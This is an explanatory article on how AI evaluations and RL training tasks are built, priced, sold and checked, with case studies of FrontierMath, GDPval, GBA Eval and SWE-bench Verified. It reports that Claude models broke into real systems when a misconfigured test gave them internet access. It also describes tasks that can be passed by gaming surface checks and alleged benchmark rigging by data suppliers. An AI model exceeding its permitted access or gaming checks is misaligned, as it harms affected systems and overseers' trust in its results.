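So Mechanize is probably right that a developer's favourite eval tasks use more compute than its RL tasks, but heavy use doesn't prove a task deserves a higher price. A better reason to pay for quality is that extra trials reduce random noise but can't correct a faulty grader. If the login checks reject a valid repair, they will reject it in all 6,000 trials, and researchers may discard a good training method as a result.

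### What a buyer receives

A company that ordered an eval of login repairs and similar work would normally want:

- The task files, with the prompts, the time limits and the tools that the model may use.
- An environment image for each task, which is a saved container that the buyer can copy thousands of times.
- The graders, including any rubrics and the instructions for the grading model.
- A reference solution to each task. A second expert may also do a blind solve, which means completing the task without seeing that solution, to confirm that it is possible.
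- Human baselines, if the buyer wants to compare the model with people. These can be a large job in themselves: METR's RE-Bench has only seven research engineering tasks, but its baseline took 71 attempts by experts.
- Documentation, and an agreement about who repairs faulty tasks and updates the software.

RL environments include most of the same material. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), contractors design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the reward, sometimes as a rubric. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic requires most of its suppliers to use particular container software so that it can manage more than a dozen suppliers at once.

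Contracts also determine who else can use the tasks. Most of the RL environment companies that Kourabi and Patel discuss supply laboratories under exclusive contracts. Mercor sells custom tasks, which belong to one customer, and ready-made collections, which several customers can buy. A shared collection is cheaper, but it is a poor way to compare the customers' models if one customer has trained on it.

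FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has public scores but almost entirely private questions, most of which belong to OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks. The terms of this arrangement are unusually well known. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it may see all of them and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about. Epoch AI has since said that it should have been more open with them. The benchmark now has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

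Governments buy evals as part of larger packages. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* tender calls for new evaluation tools that only the Commission may use, a standard procedure for applying them, a reporting template and regular briefings on new risks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead three years of this work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

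### What tasks cost

Most published prices are for RL tasks. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder had mostly seen prices in that range and said $20,000 was possible but rare. Two founders independently said exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter.

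The environment can cost far more than a single task. A replica of an ordinary website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and the buyer can reuse it for later models. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. But one replica can support hundreds of tasks, and if the Slack copy were used for 300, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each.

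Foody gave a wider range in the 2026 talk, from $50 to $10,000 per task. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before it adds a profit. Foody gave $2,000 as an example price and said that certain leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. A customer buying that many at that price would pay Mercor $1.2 billion a year. The host put Mercor's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, so either very few customers buy on that scale or most tasks cost much less than $2,000.

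Prices for evals are much harder to find. The best figure comes from *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), Mercor's benchmark of 200 tasks in banking, consulting, law and medicine, for which experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics. Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the tasks, or over $2,500 each. That is above the usual range for RL tasks, as we would expect from Mechanize's argument, but it is one company's statement about the cost of its own showcase, so we can't infer from it what a laboratory pays for a private eval.

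Other figures are harder to turn into a price per task. Humanity's Last Exam gave $500,000 in prizes for the best questions, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity’s Last Exam*, but many of the other contributors received only co-authorship. The European tender, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, covers workshops and risk monitoring as well as evals.

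The lack of prices may be partly because the market for evals is smaller. An employee of an RL environment startup told Barber and Denain that requests for RL were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. That is one person's guess about one company's orders, and it excludes evals that laboratories build for themselves. Sellers also may not price evals separately, since Foody says customers can use the same graders for evals or for training.

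### How a rubric becomes a reward

RL needs a number for every attempt. Tests supply one for the login task, but most professional work has no such test, so developers increasingly use rubrics. Each criterion has a weight, and a grading model decides whether the response meets it:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A rubric for answering someone who reports chest pain might give 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for asking which medicines they take, and 2 for using plain language. A response that mentions the ambulance in plain language scores 7/10, or 0.7, and one that asks about medicines in plain language scores 0.5. An eval would report the average, 0.6. GRPO, with only these two attempts, would give the first an advantage of +1 and the second −1, and training would make answers like the first more likely. If the first had scored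 0.2 instead, the second would have had the positive advantage. GRPO rewards a response for being better than the model's other attempts, even if all of them are poor.

Wolfe calls this method explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grading model reads the whole rubric, including the weights, and chooses one overall score. This avoids a fixed formula that may need a lot of tuning, but gives the developer less control over how much each criterion counts.

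The *Rubrics* page of OpenEnv, an open-source toolkit for RL environments, shows the same idea in code. A rubric there is a small program that takes the model's action and its result and returns a number. The same program can supply the reward during training and the score in an eval.

Wolfe's examples also fit Mechanize's idea that training calls for quantity and evals for quality. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, an eval of medical conversations, with separate criteria for each conversation. For an experiment in training on rubrics, researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts. But Foody says commercial laboratories still pay experts to write some rubrics for RL, because a leading model might get half of the criteria for its own mistakes wrong, which is too noisy for training.

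### Why a task can't do both jobs

Once a model has trained on the login task, its score on that task is no longer an independent test of whether it can repair logins. The model may have learned to repair logins in general, or only to make the one change that this grader accepts. A developer can move a task from an eval into training data, but can't safely move it back for that model or for later versions built from it.

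Yang suspects that something similar affects public software tests. In one of Mechanize's evals, models have 24 hours to build a program that plays Game Boy Advance games. They do badly on a public set of tests for these programs, but models tend to do very well on the public tests for web browsers. Yang presumes that many RL environments use the browser tests for grading, while few developers train on the Game Boy tests. This is plausible, but models have probably also read far more about browsers during pretraining, which could explain some of the difference.

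After the training run that Foody described, the model's corporate law score rose from 4.7% to 26.6% on APEX-Agents, the collection that supplied the training tasks. Foody says the model also improved on GDPVal and the original APEX. Those gains are more persuasive because they were on tasks from outside the training set, and so suggest that the model learned something it could use on other work.

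To keep its own tests independent, DeepSeek drew its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023. It also removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with an eval question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. This kind of filter misses reworded questions, and DeepSeek acknowledges that benchmarks released before 2024 may have leaked into its training data in that form.

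## Who builds evals, and who pays for them?

Laboratories write many of their own evals. They also buy tasks from data companies and use tests from universities, non-profits, governments and firms that rank models. Some organisations fill more than one of these roles. Mercor, for instance, sells training tasks to laboratories and publishes a benchmark that ranks their models.

### Laboratories' own teams

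Anthropic's guide to evals recommends that a central team maintain the shared software while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run them. Anthropic uses this arrangement itself. The people who maintain the software usually lack the specialist knowledge that the tasks require, such as what a good contract review looks like.

OpenAI's GDPval is a lab-built eval that the public can see. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "The fierce AI data companies"), a 2026 Chinese trade report from Huxiu, says that OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and picked 44 occupations within them.

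Barber and Denain's interviewees gave several reasons for building evals in-house. A laboratory avoids paying a supplier's profit margin, and it keeps its training priorities confidential, since a rival could learn a good deal about its next model from a list of its private evals. In some subjects, such as AI research, its own staff are the experts. One startup founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing".

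Laboratories still buy tasks, mainly because they can't hire enough specialists quickly. A laboratory that wants 200 radiology tasks next month would struggle to recruit the radiologists itself. Another founder said the main value of the large data companies is that "they have the guys". The right people are also getting harder to find. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told Huxiu that a good Python programmer is no longer enough, and that the company needs to see how that person connects a customer-management system to other tools.

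Companies also use outside evaluators for their independence, since readers have good reason to discount a company's score on a test that it wrote, ran and marked itself.

A second Chinese trade report, Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) ("The hidden world of large-model data"), quotes a purchasing manager who gives less flattering reasons for buying data. The manager says Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they have budgeted for, so they spend the data budget anyway. The manager also says that using outside suppliers puts some distance between a company and data that may break copyright or privacy rules. These comments were about training data, and the manager is the only source for both claims.

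### Data companies

Yunzhong He, who leads post-training and evals research at Scale AI, groups the data companies by origin in an October 2026 TMTPost interview, *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* ("Who writes, sells and marks the exams for large models?"). Mercor and Handshake began as recruitment businesses. Scale began with crowdsourcing, giving small jobs to a large pool of casual workers. Some newer companies generate synthetic data, and others come from a single industry. He says full-time staff are usually more skilled, while a crowd is more flexible but makes quality harder to guarantee.

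Each of the big companies also publishes evals. Scale made Humanity's Last Exam with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, Surge AI had eight public benchmarks in August 2026, covering subjects from reading charts to research mathematics, and combined them into a single score called the Tuesday Work Index. Mechanize, a smaller company, started with RL environments and evals and never ran a labelling business. AfterQuery sells training data to laboratories.

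Mercor's main benchmark is APEX, the AI Productivity Index, in which a language model grades answers against rubrics written by experts. In the first results, published in 2025, GPT-5 scored highest of 23 models, with 64.2%. A later set of tasks, APEX-Agents, tests models on work that requires them to use tools. Mercor pays for APEX itself, which gives it publicity among the laboratories that buy its tasks.

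These companies have grown very fast. Most of the figures below are from Contrary Research and were current in August 2026. Mercor's $10 billion valuation is also in the Fortune article *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The AfterQuery figures are from TMTPost.

| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, gross (mid-2026) | $10 billion (October 2025), in talks at $20 billion (July 2026) |
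| Surge AI | $1.2 billion (2024) | None, as it has taken no outside investment |
| Scale AI | $870 million (2024) | $29 billion (June 2025) |
| Handshake | $1 billion a year, gross, from AI work (2026) | $3.5 billion (January 2022) |
| micro1 | $500 million a year, gross (August 2026) | $500 million (September 2025) |
| AfterQuery | Not published | $3.2 billion according to press reports (September 2026), up from $300 million in April |

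"Gross" revenue presumably includes what the companies pay their experts, so the companies keep much less than these figures. The revenue also comes from all their work for laboratories, and evals are probably a small part of it.

The money comes from a few customers. Meta paid Surge $150 million in 2024, and Google's contract grew to more than $100 million a year. Customers can also leave quickly. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI then ended their contracts with Scale, because Scale knew what they were working on and a competitor now owned nearly half of it.

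### Universities and non-profits

A centre at the University of California, Berkeley, built the benchmark Agents' Last Exam with more than 300 industry experts. The experts submitted projects from their own jobs, and the benchmark covers 55 occupations. Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, told TMTPost that models improved quickly at programming partly because programming had so many benchmarks with clear right answers. The team hopes to bring the same progress to other fields. Universities usually fund such work from grants and donations, and people often contribute in return for co-authorship.

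Epoch AI is more open about its funding than most non-profits. It lists nine grants from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving since 2022, totaling about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. It also names its paying clients, but not what they paid. These have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, the British government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch AI also sells custom benchmarks.

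METR, which built the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, focuses on whether AI agents could become dangerous. It is funded mainly by donations. As of 2025, it said it didn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some had given it free model access and computing credits. In 2025 METR was also a client of Epoch AI, which worked on a software engineering benchmark for it.

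### Governments and ranking firms

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for risks such as helping with cyberattacks, and gives away its evaluation harness, Inspect. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In 2025, CAISI also published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, whose weights anyone can download.

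Firms that rank models publish results for free and sell related services. Artificial Analysis combines many evals into its Intelligence Index and sells subscriptions and private benchmarking. Vals AI tests models on work in fields such as law and finance, and keeps many of its questions private so that developers can't train on them. Arena, which grew out of the Berkeley project Chatbot Arena, shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It also sells evaluations to developers, who can test models there privately before release.

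Contrary Research reports that Edwin Chen, Surge's chief executive, has criticised Arena for rewarding neat formatting and emojis over accuracy. Many researchers share his concern, but Surge sells expert judgement as the alternative.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it under confidentiality agreements, with instructions not to email the problems or put them into online editors. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it solved about 25% of FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. No one had publicly mentioned OpenAI's role before then.

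In January 2025 a contractor on the project posted a complaint on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor wrote that most contributors had believed only Epoch AI would see the problems and run the tests. The Decoder reported that the mathematicians still hadn't heard about OpenAI's involvement after the o3 announcement.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder over its contract, which had prevented it from naming its funder or revealing that OpenAI could see much of the dataset. He said OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

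A few days later Epoch AI published the terms of the deal, including the holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI hadn't done so systematically. Neither side published the price, though one commenter on the forum guessed from Epoch AI's job advertisements that it was between $400,000 and $2 million.

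Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He wanted OpenAI to explain whether it had trained on the FrontierMath problems, even indirectly. OpenAI said that it hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

The economist Paul Romer attacked the holdout in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He pointed out that OpenAI could see the 50 questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. He also noticed that Epoch AI's staff disagreed about whether the holdout existed yet. Besiroglu had written as if it did, while the lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

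Several commenters on the forum thought that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the main concern. A company that holds the questions can run them on hundreds of small models and checkpoints and keep whatever raises the score. Rivals couldn't do this because they had to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models. One commenter also objected on safety grounds, guessing that some contributors had meant to help warn of dangerous abilities. This commenter argued that giving OpenAI the problems would mostly speed up the development of those abilities.

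The complaint about secrecy seems the strongest, since Epoch AI conceded it. The evidence of cheating is weaker. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's original score was false.

Epoch AI later made a stronger holdout. For Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems that OpenAI paid for afterwards, it withheld 20 of the 48 problems completely, questions included. This answers Romer's objection for that tier, though OpenAI can still read every question in the older Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two kinds of problem:

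| Set | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have done better on the problems in the middle column. It did in Tiers 1–3, but it did much worse on them in Tier 4. Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant, so chance could explain both. An earlier model shows a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and OpenAI had never seen five of them.

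OpenAI paid Epoch AI again in 2026, this time for an audit of the FrontierMath data, and Epoch AI still discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. The launch post for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4. If that score covers all 41 private problems in the current version, the model missed only one. It would then have solved nearly all the problems OpenAI couldn't see, so privileged access couldn't explain much of the score.

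### Selling the test and the training data

A data company that publishes a benchmark has a reason to make it hard, because low scores get attention and show laboratories a weakness that the company can offer to fix. In *Welcome to The Era of Evals* (Foody, 2025), Mercor's chief executive makes two reasonable points that also help the company's sales: laboratories face a "dire shortage" of relevant evals, and the same environments can be used to train models and evaluate them.

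Huxiu claims that some Chinese companies go much further, and compares them to cram schools for the Mathematical Olympiad. In its account, a company announces a benchmark on which nearly every well-known model fails, while one partner's model does remarkably well. The company then sells closely related training data to the worried labs. To keep scores low, some companies allegedly use graders that reject valid solutions, leave instructions ambiguous, or combine unrelated tasks into one very long task. In a blog quoted by the article, post-training researcher Jinyan Su asks who would buy these companies' data if models scored well.

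It is hard to say how common this is. The article names no company that rigged a benchmark. It also takes several facts from the news outlet that wrote Huxiu's earlier report, so the two aren't independent. The earlier report mentions suppliers selling questions to raise benchmark scores, but attributes this only to unnamed sources.

Yunzhong He, who works in the industry, offers partial support. He told TMTPost that the data that improves a model is closely related to how a benchmark grades it, and that a company producing large amounts of data resembling a benchmark may simply be helping models score well on it. His comments confirm that the temptation exists, but not that anyone has committed fraud. When Mercor itself trained a model on APEX-Agents tasks, the model's corporate law score on that collection rose more than fivefold, which shows how much matching data can raise a score.

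Selling both evals and training data isn't always harmful. If a benchmark shows that a model is bad at contract law, and the laboratory buys good contract tasks to train it on, the model may well get better at contract law. Sun argues that chasing a score is fine when the tasks are worth doing. A sceptical buyer can check whether the model also improves on evals from somebody else. According to Huxiu, Chinese developers now train models with and without each supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

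### Depending on the laboratory

An outside evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if it sells no training data. Epoch AI was able to test GPT-5.4 before its release because OpenAI gave it access. A company that disliked the results could refuse access next time, and an evaluator that published its scores a month after everyone else would have fewer readers. Government institutes have some of the same problem, because early access is still mostly voluntary in Britain and the United States.

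Evaluators also have a financial incentive to stay on good terms with their clients. Epoch AI says it insists on editorial independence over what it publishes, discloses sponsorship and data access, and charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Donations now pay for most of its work, so losing one laboratory's contract would probably hurt it less than losing Google as a client would hurt Surge. Disclosure lets readers judge a result for themselves, but it doesn't remove the incentive to please a client.

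### The Mercor breach

A lab that buys evals also has to trust the supplier's security. In late March 2026 hackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes and stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Nolan reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed to Fortune it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

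The hacking group Lapsus$ said it had taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor hadn't confirmed the total.

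Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Meta later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. Mercor denies the allegations.

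The most detailed account of what leaked about evals is a blog post by ajing (2026), who worked from published analyses rather than the stolen files. According to the post, the data included 84 workspaces of tasks, rubrics, model outputs and human judgements produced for OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Amazon and others. OpenAI's projects supposedly used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to check the experts' work, while Anthropic's compared Claude's answers with GPT-4's. Rubrics averaged about four criteria per task, each marked as met or not met. Some included "hurdle" criteria, and a response that failed one scored zero overall, so a model couldn't earn points for style after getting the essential part wrong.

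Some of this is guesswork. One of the underlying analyses, the anonymous *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, rests on two small sample files that Lapsus$ shared. ajing describes a table of paired comparisons as OpenAI's system for ranking model outputs, but its columns are labelled "winnerResumeId" and "loserResumeId", so it more likely ranks the CVs of people who applied to work for Mercor.

Mercor says the breach had little effect on customers' data because many customers work on their own platforms. The blog partly supports this by describing Mercor's contractors working inside OpenAI's software. Mercor's own benchmark, APEX, had no such protection. According to ajing, all of its tasks, criteria and reference answers are now available to any buyer. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, a developer could train on the answers and get a high score, and outsiders would find it hard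 to tell whether that score reflected real ability.

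## How is an eval built and checked?

Building an eval starts with finding something that current models do badly but not hopelessly. In Mechanize's discussion of evals, Ege Erdil uses the example of testing whether GPT-5.5 can pick up a microphone. Every version of the model would score zero, so nobody could learn anything from the test. Erdil advises using a model for real work, noticing where it falls short, and then thinking about how a program could tell a good result from a bad one.

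A task that is easy to grade may not measure the intended skill. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow instructions, checks things like word counts and forbidden characters. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) points out that a model can pass some IFEval tasks by writing nonsense with no commas and no letter "c".

### From an idea to a finished task

Suppose a developer notices that its model writes insecure login code and wants an eval for this. The developer could collect tasks from public records of bugs that programmers have reported and fixed, or pay experts to write new tasks. Collecting is much cheaper, but the people who wrote the collected prompts and tests did not design them for an eval.

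An eval should include some tasks where the right choice is to do nothing. When Anthropic built evals of web search for its chatbot, it included questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and others it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. If the evals had only the first kind, a model that searches for everything could get the best score. Similarly, a login eval needs a few websites whose login already works.

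Each task's author writes a reference solution and runs the graders on it. If the solution fails, something is wrong with the task or the graders. If it passes, the task can be solved, but perhaps only by someone who knows what the graders look for. A second expert should therefore try the task without seeing the reference solution or the graders. Suppose the prompt asks for a record of blocked logins "in the security log", and the author's solution writes to a file called security.log. The second expert could reasonably create a file called auth.log and fail. According to Anthropic, some Terminal-Bench tasks had this fault because their tests expected a script in a particular place that the prompt didn't mention. Adding a line to the prompt usually fixes the problem. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passed.

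A model grader also has to be checked. At Surge AI, as Mehta and colleagues describe it, the person who writes a criterion grades a sample response by hand and checks whether the grader gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. This second check is needed because a grader that passes almost everything would still be right about good responses. In one case, the criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writer changed the criterion to specify repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, and the grader then judged both versions of the response correctly.

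Next, the developer runs current models on the tasks several times. Tasks that every model passes can't be used to distinguish between models. If no model passes a task, the task itself may be broken, and Anthropic says this is usually the case when a strong model fails 100 times out of 100. Someone then has to read the transcripts to decide whether the model or the grader caused each failure. METR found that in several tasks in one of its benchmarks, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the graders required agents to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated target.

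The developer repairs faulty tasks or discards them. Discarding every disputed task would be quicker, but it would bias the eval towards work that is easy to specify.

Each repair can change the scores, so the documentation should record what changed and when. Epoch AI's page for a benchmark based on a card game notes that Epoch banned one card in September 2026. Epoch also used to run each model at two settings and keep the better result, and the leaderboard still shows some of those scores. Without the note, a reader could easily mistake a change of method for a difference between models. Version numbers also help prevent this mistake.

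The test environment also has to be isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems because a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to measure how well models do the work that professionals are paid for. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, were digital. They used GPT-4o to classify every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation. Workers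 in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

The experts who wrote the tasks needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task is based on something a professional actually produced, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. It consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the expert's finished work. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks, and the experts revised them between reviews.

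Most of this work has no single correct answer, so OpenAI grades it by comparison. Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the human's work and the model's work without being told which is which. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for the first results, in which Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, then more than a year old, scored 13.7%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

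Later GDPval scores are harder to track. The results table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 has no GDPval row. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. According to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Claude Fable 5 led GDPval-AA in June 2026 with a rating of 1932. These ratings can't be converted into a percentage of wins against professionals, so they can't be compared directly with the original GDPval scores.

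Expert grading is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples from each model for each of the 220 tasks and had three people grade each sample, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for one person. Graders who ranked several models at once would have needed less time per model.

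To save time, OpenAI trained a model to do the grading. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small mainly because the experts disagree so often. OpenAI still recommends human graders, though they weren't completely blind to which model wrote an answer, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

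The experts' written reasons showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, which a score alone would not have revealed. The researchers then wrote a general prompt telling it to turn its files into images and look at them before finishing. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its work in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

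GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The prompt contains all the information the model needs, and the model has no colleagues to ask or company software to learn. Models did worse in an experiment where the prompts gave less context.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) later compared GDPval with what the company's customers do. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift faster towards the strongest models. The correlation was 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This is weak evidence, because a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. With 19 departments, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 15% of the time even if GDPval improvement and the speed of the shift were unrelated.

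Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject GDPval's choice of occupations. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields, so an eval of the strongest models should focus on those fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. This seems right for measuring the most valuable work the best models can do, but GDPval's selection makes more sense for measuring how much ordinary office work models could take over.

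### GBA Eval

GBA Eval, a 24-hour test from Mechanize, has one task. The model must write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a program that imitates the handheld console closely enough to run its games. Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (*Introducing GBA Eval*, 2026) chose the task because the console has no source of randomness, so the same game with the same button presses at the same moments always produces the same pictures.

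This makes it possible to grade gameplay automatically. Mechanize has recorded sequences of button presses, such as those that complete a game's first few levels. The grader feeds each recording to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an existing emulator known for its accuracy, and compares every frame. It also compares the sound and runs small test programs that exercise parts of the hardware. According to Epoch AI, replayed games count most towards the score.

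Models can also run the reference emulator while they work, so they could play the games and look for differences, but in practice they don't. Stephen Yang said in Mechanize's discussion that most models only check that a game starts. More sophisticated ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, sometimes press a button to get past the start menu. The emulators that models build usually start games well but go wrong once someone plays. If the grader had checked only the start screen, every model would have scored much higher.

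The recordings are a cheap substitute for users. Real emulators improve over years as players report faults, some of which might appear once in a million frames. Human testers would be too expensive for an eval that developers run repeatedly. Simulated users are affordable, but Erdil says hundreds of copies of a language model tend to try the same few things, while people do many things nobody planned for. Yang says a fully realistic test of a software engineer would have to simulate a whole company, including conversations with co-workers.

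GDPval and GBA Eval make different trade-offs between realism and human effort. GDPval covers 44 occupations and has professionals judge the results, which takes about 2,000 hours per model. GBA Eval needs no human time for grading once the recordings exist, but it covers one unusual program with a precise specification. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its rankings may not match general skill in software engineering. They present it as an example of careful grading, and it also advertises what Mechanize sells.

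Evals with realistic tasks also tend to have few of them, because each attempt is expensive. Google's Android benchmark has 30 tasks, and a full run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $376 on average and took 7.9 hours, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*. The model passed 28% of the tasks, with a margin of error from 13% to 42%.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was probably the most quoted coding benchmark of 2025, and its history shows how flaws can survive a careful check. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains 2,294 pairs of issues and pull requests from 12 Python projects. An issue is a report of a fault in an open-source project on the website GitHub. A programmer who fixes it submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. The grader runs the pull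 request's tests, which the model doesn't receive, along with older tests that the change shouldn't break.

This was a clever way to get thousands of realistic tasks without paying anyone to write them. But the programmers wrote their tests to check their own fixes, and the tests often depend on details that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks for diagrams to use certain information about types. The programmer who fixed it happened to write a function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start.

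Other tests check for things the model was never asked to do. One task comes from a pull request for the mathematics software SymPy that fixed three issues. The tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only the last one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the issue in the prompt but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI knew about such problems early on. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and that August it released 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024)). Scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

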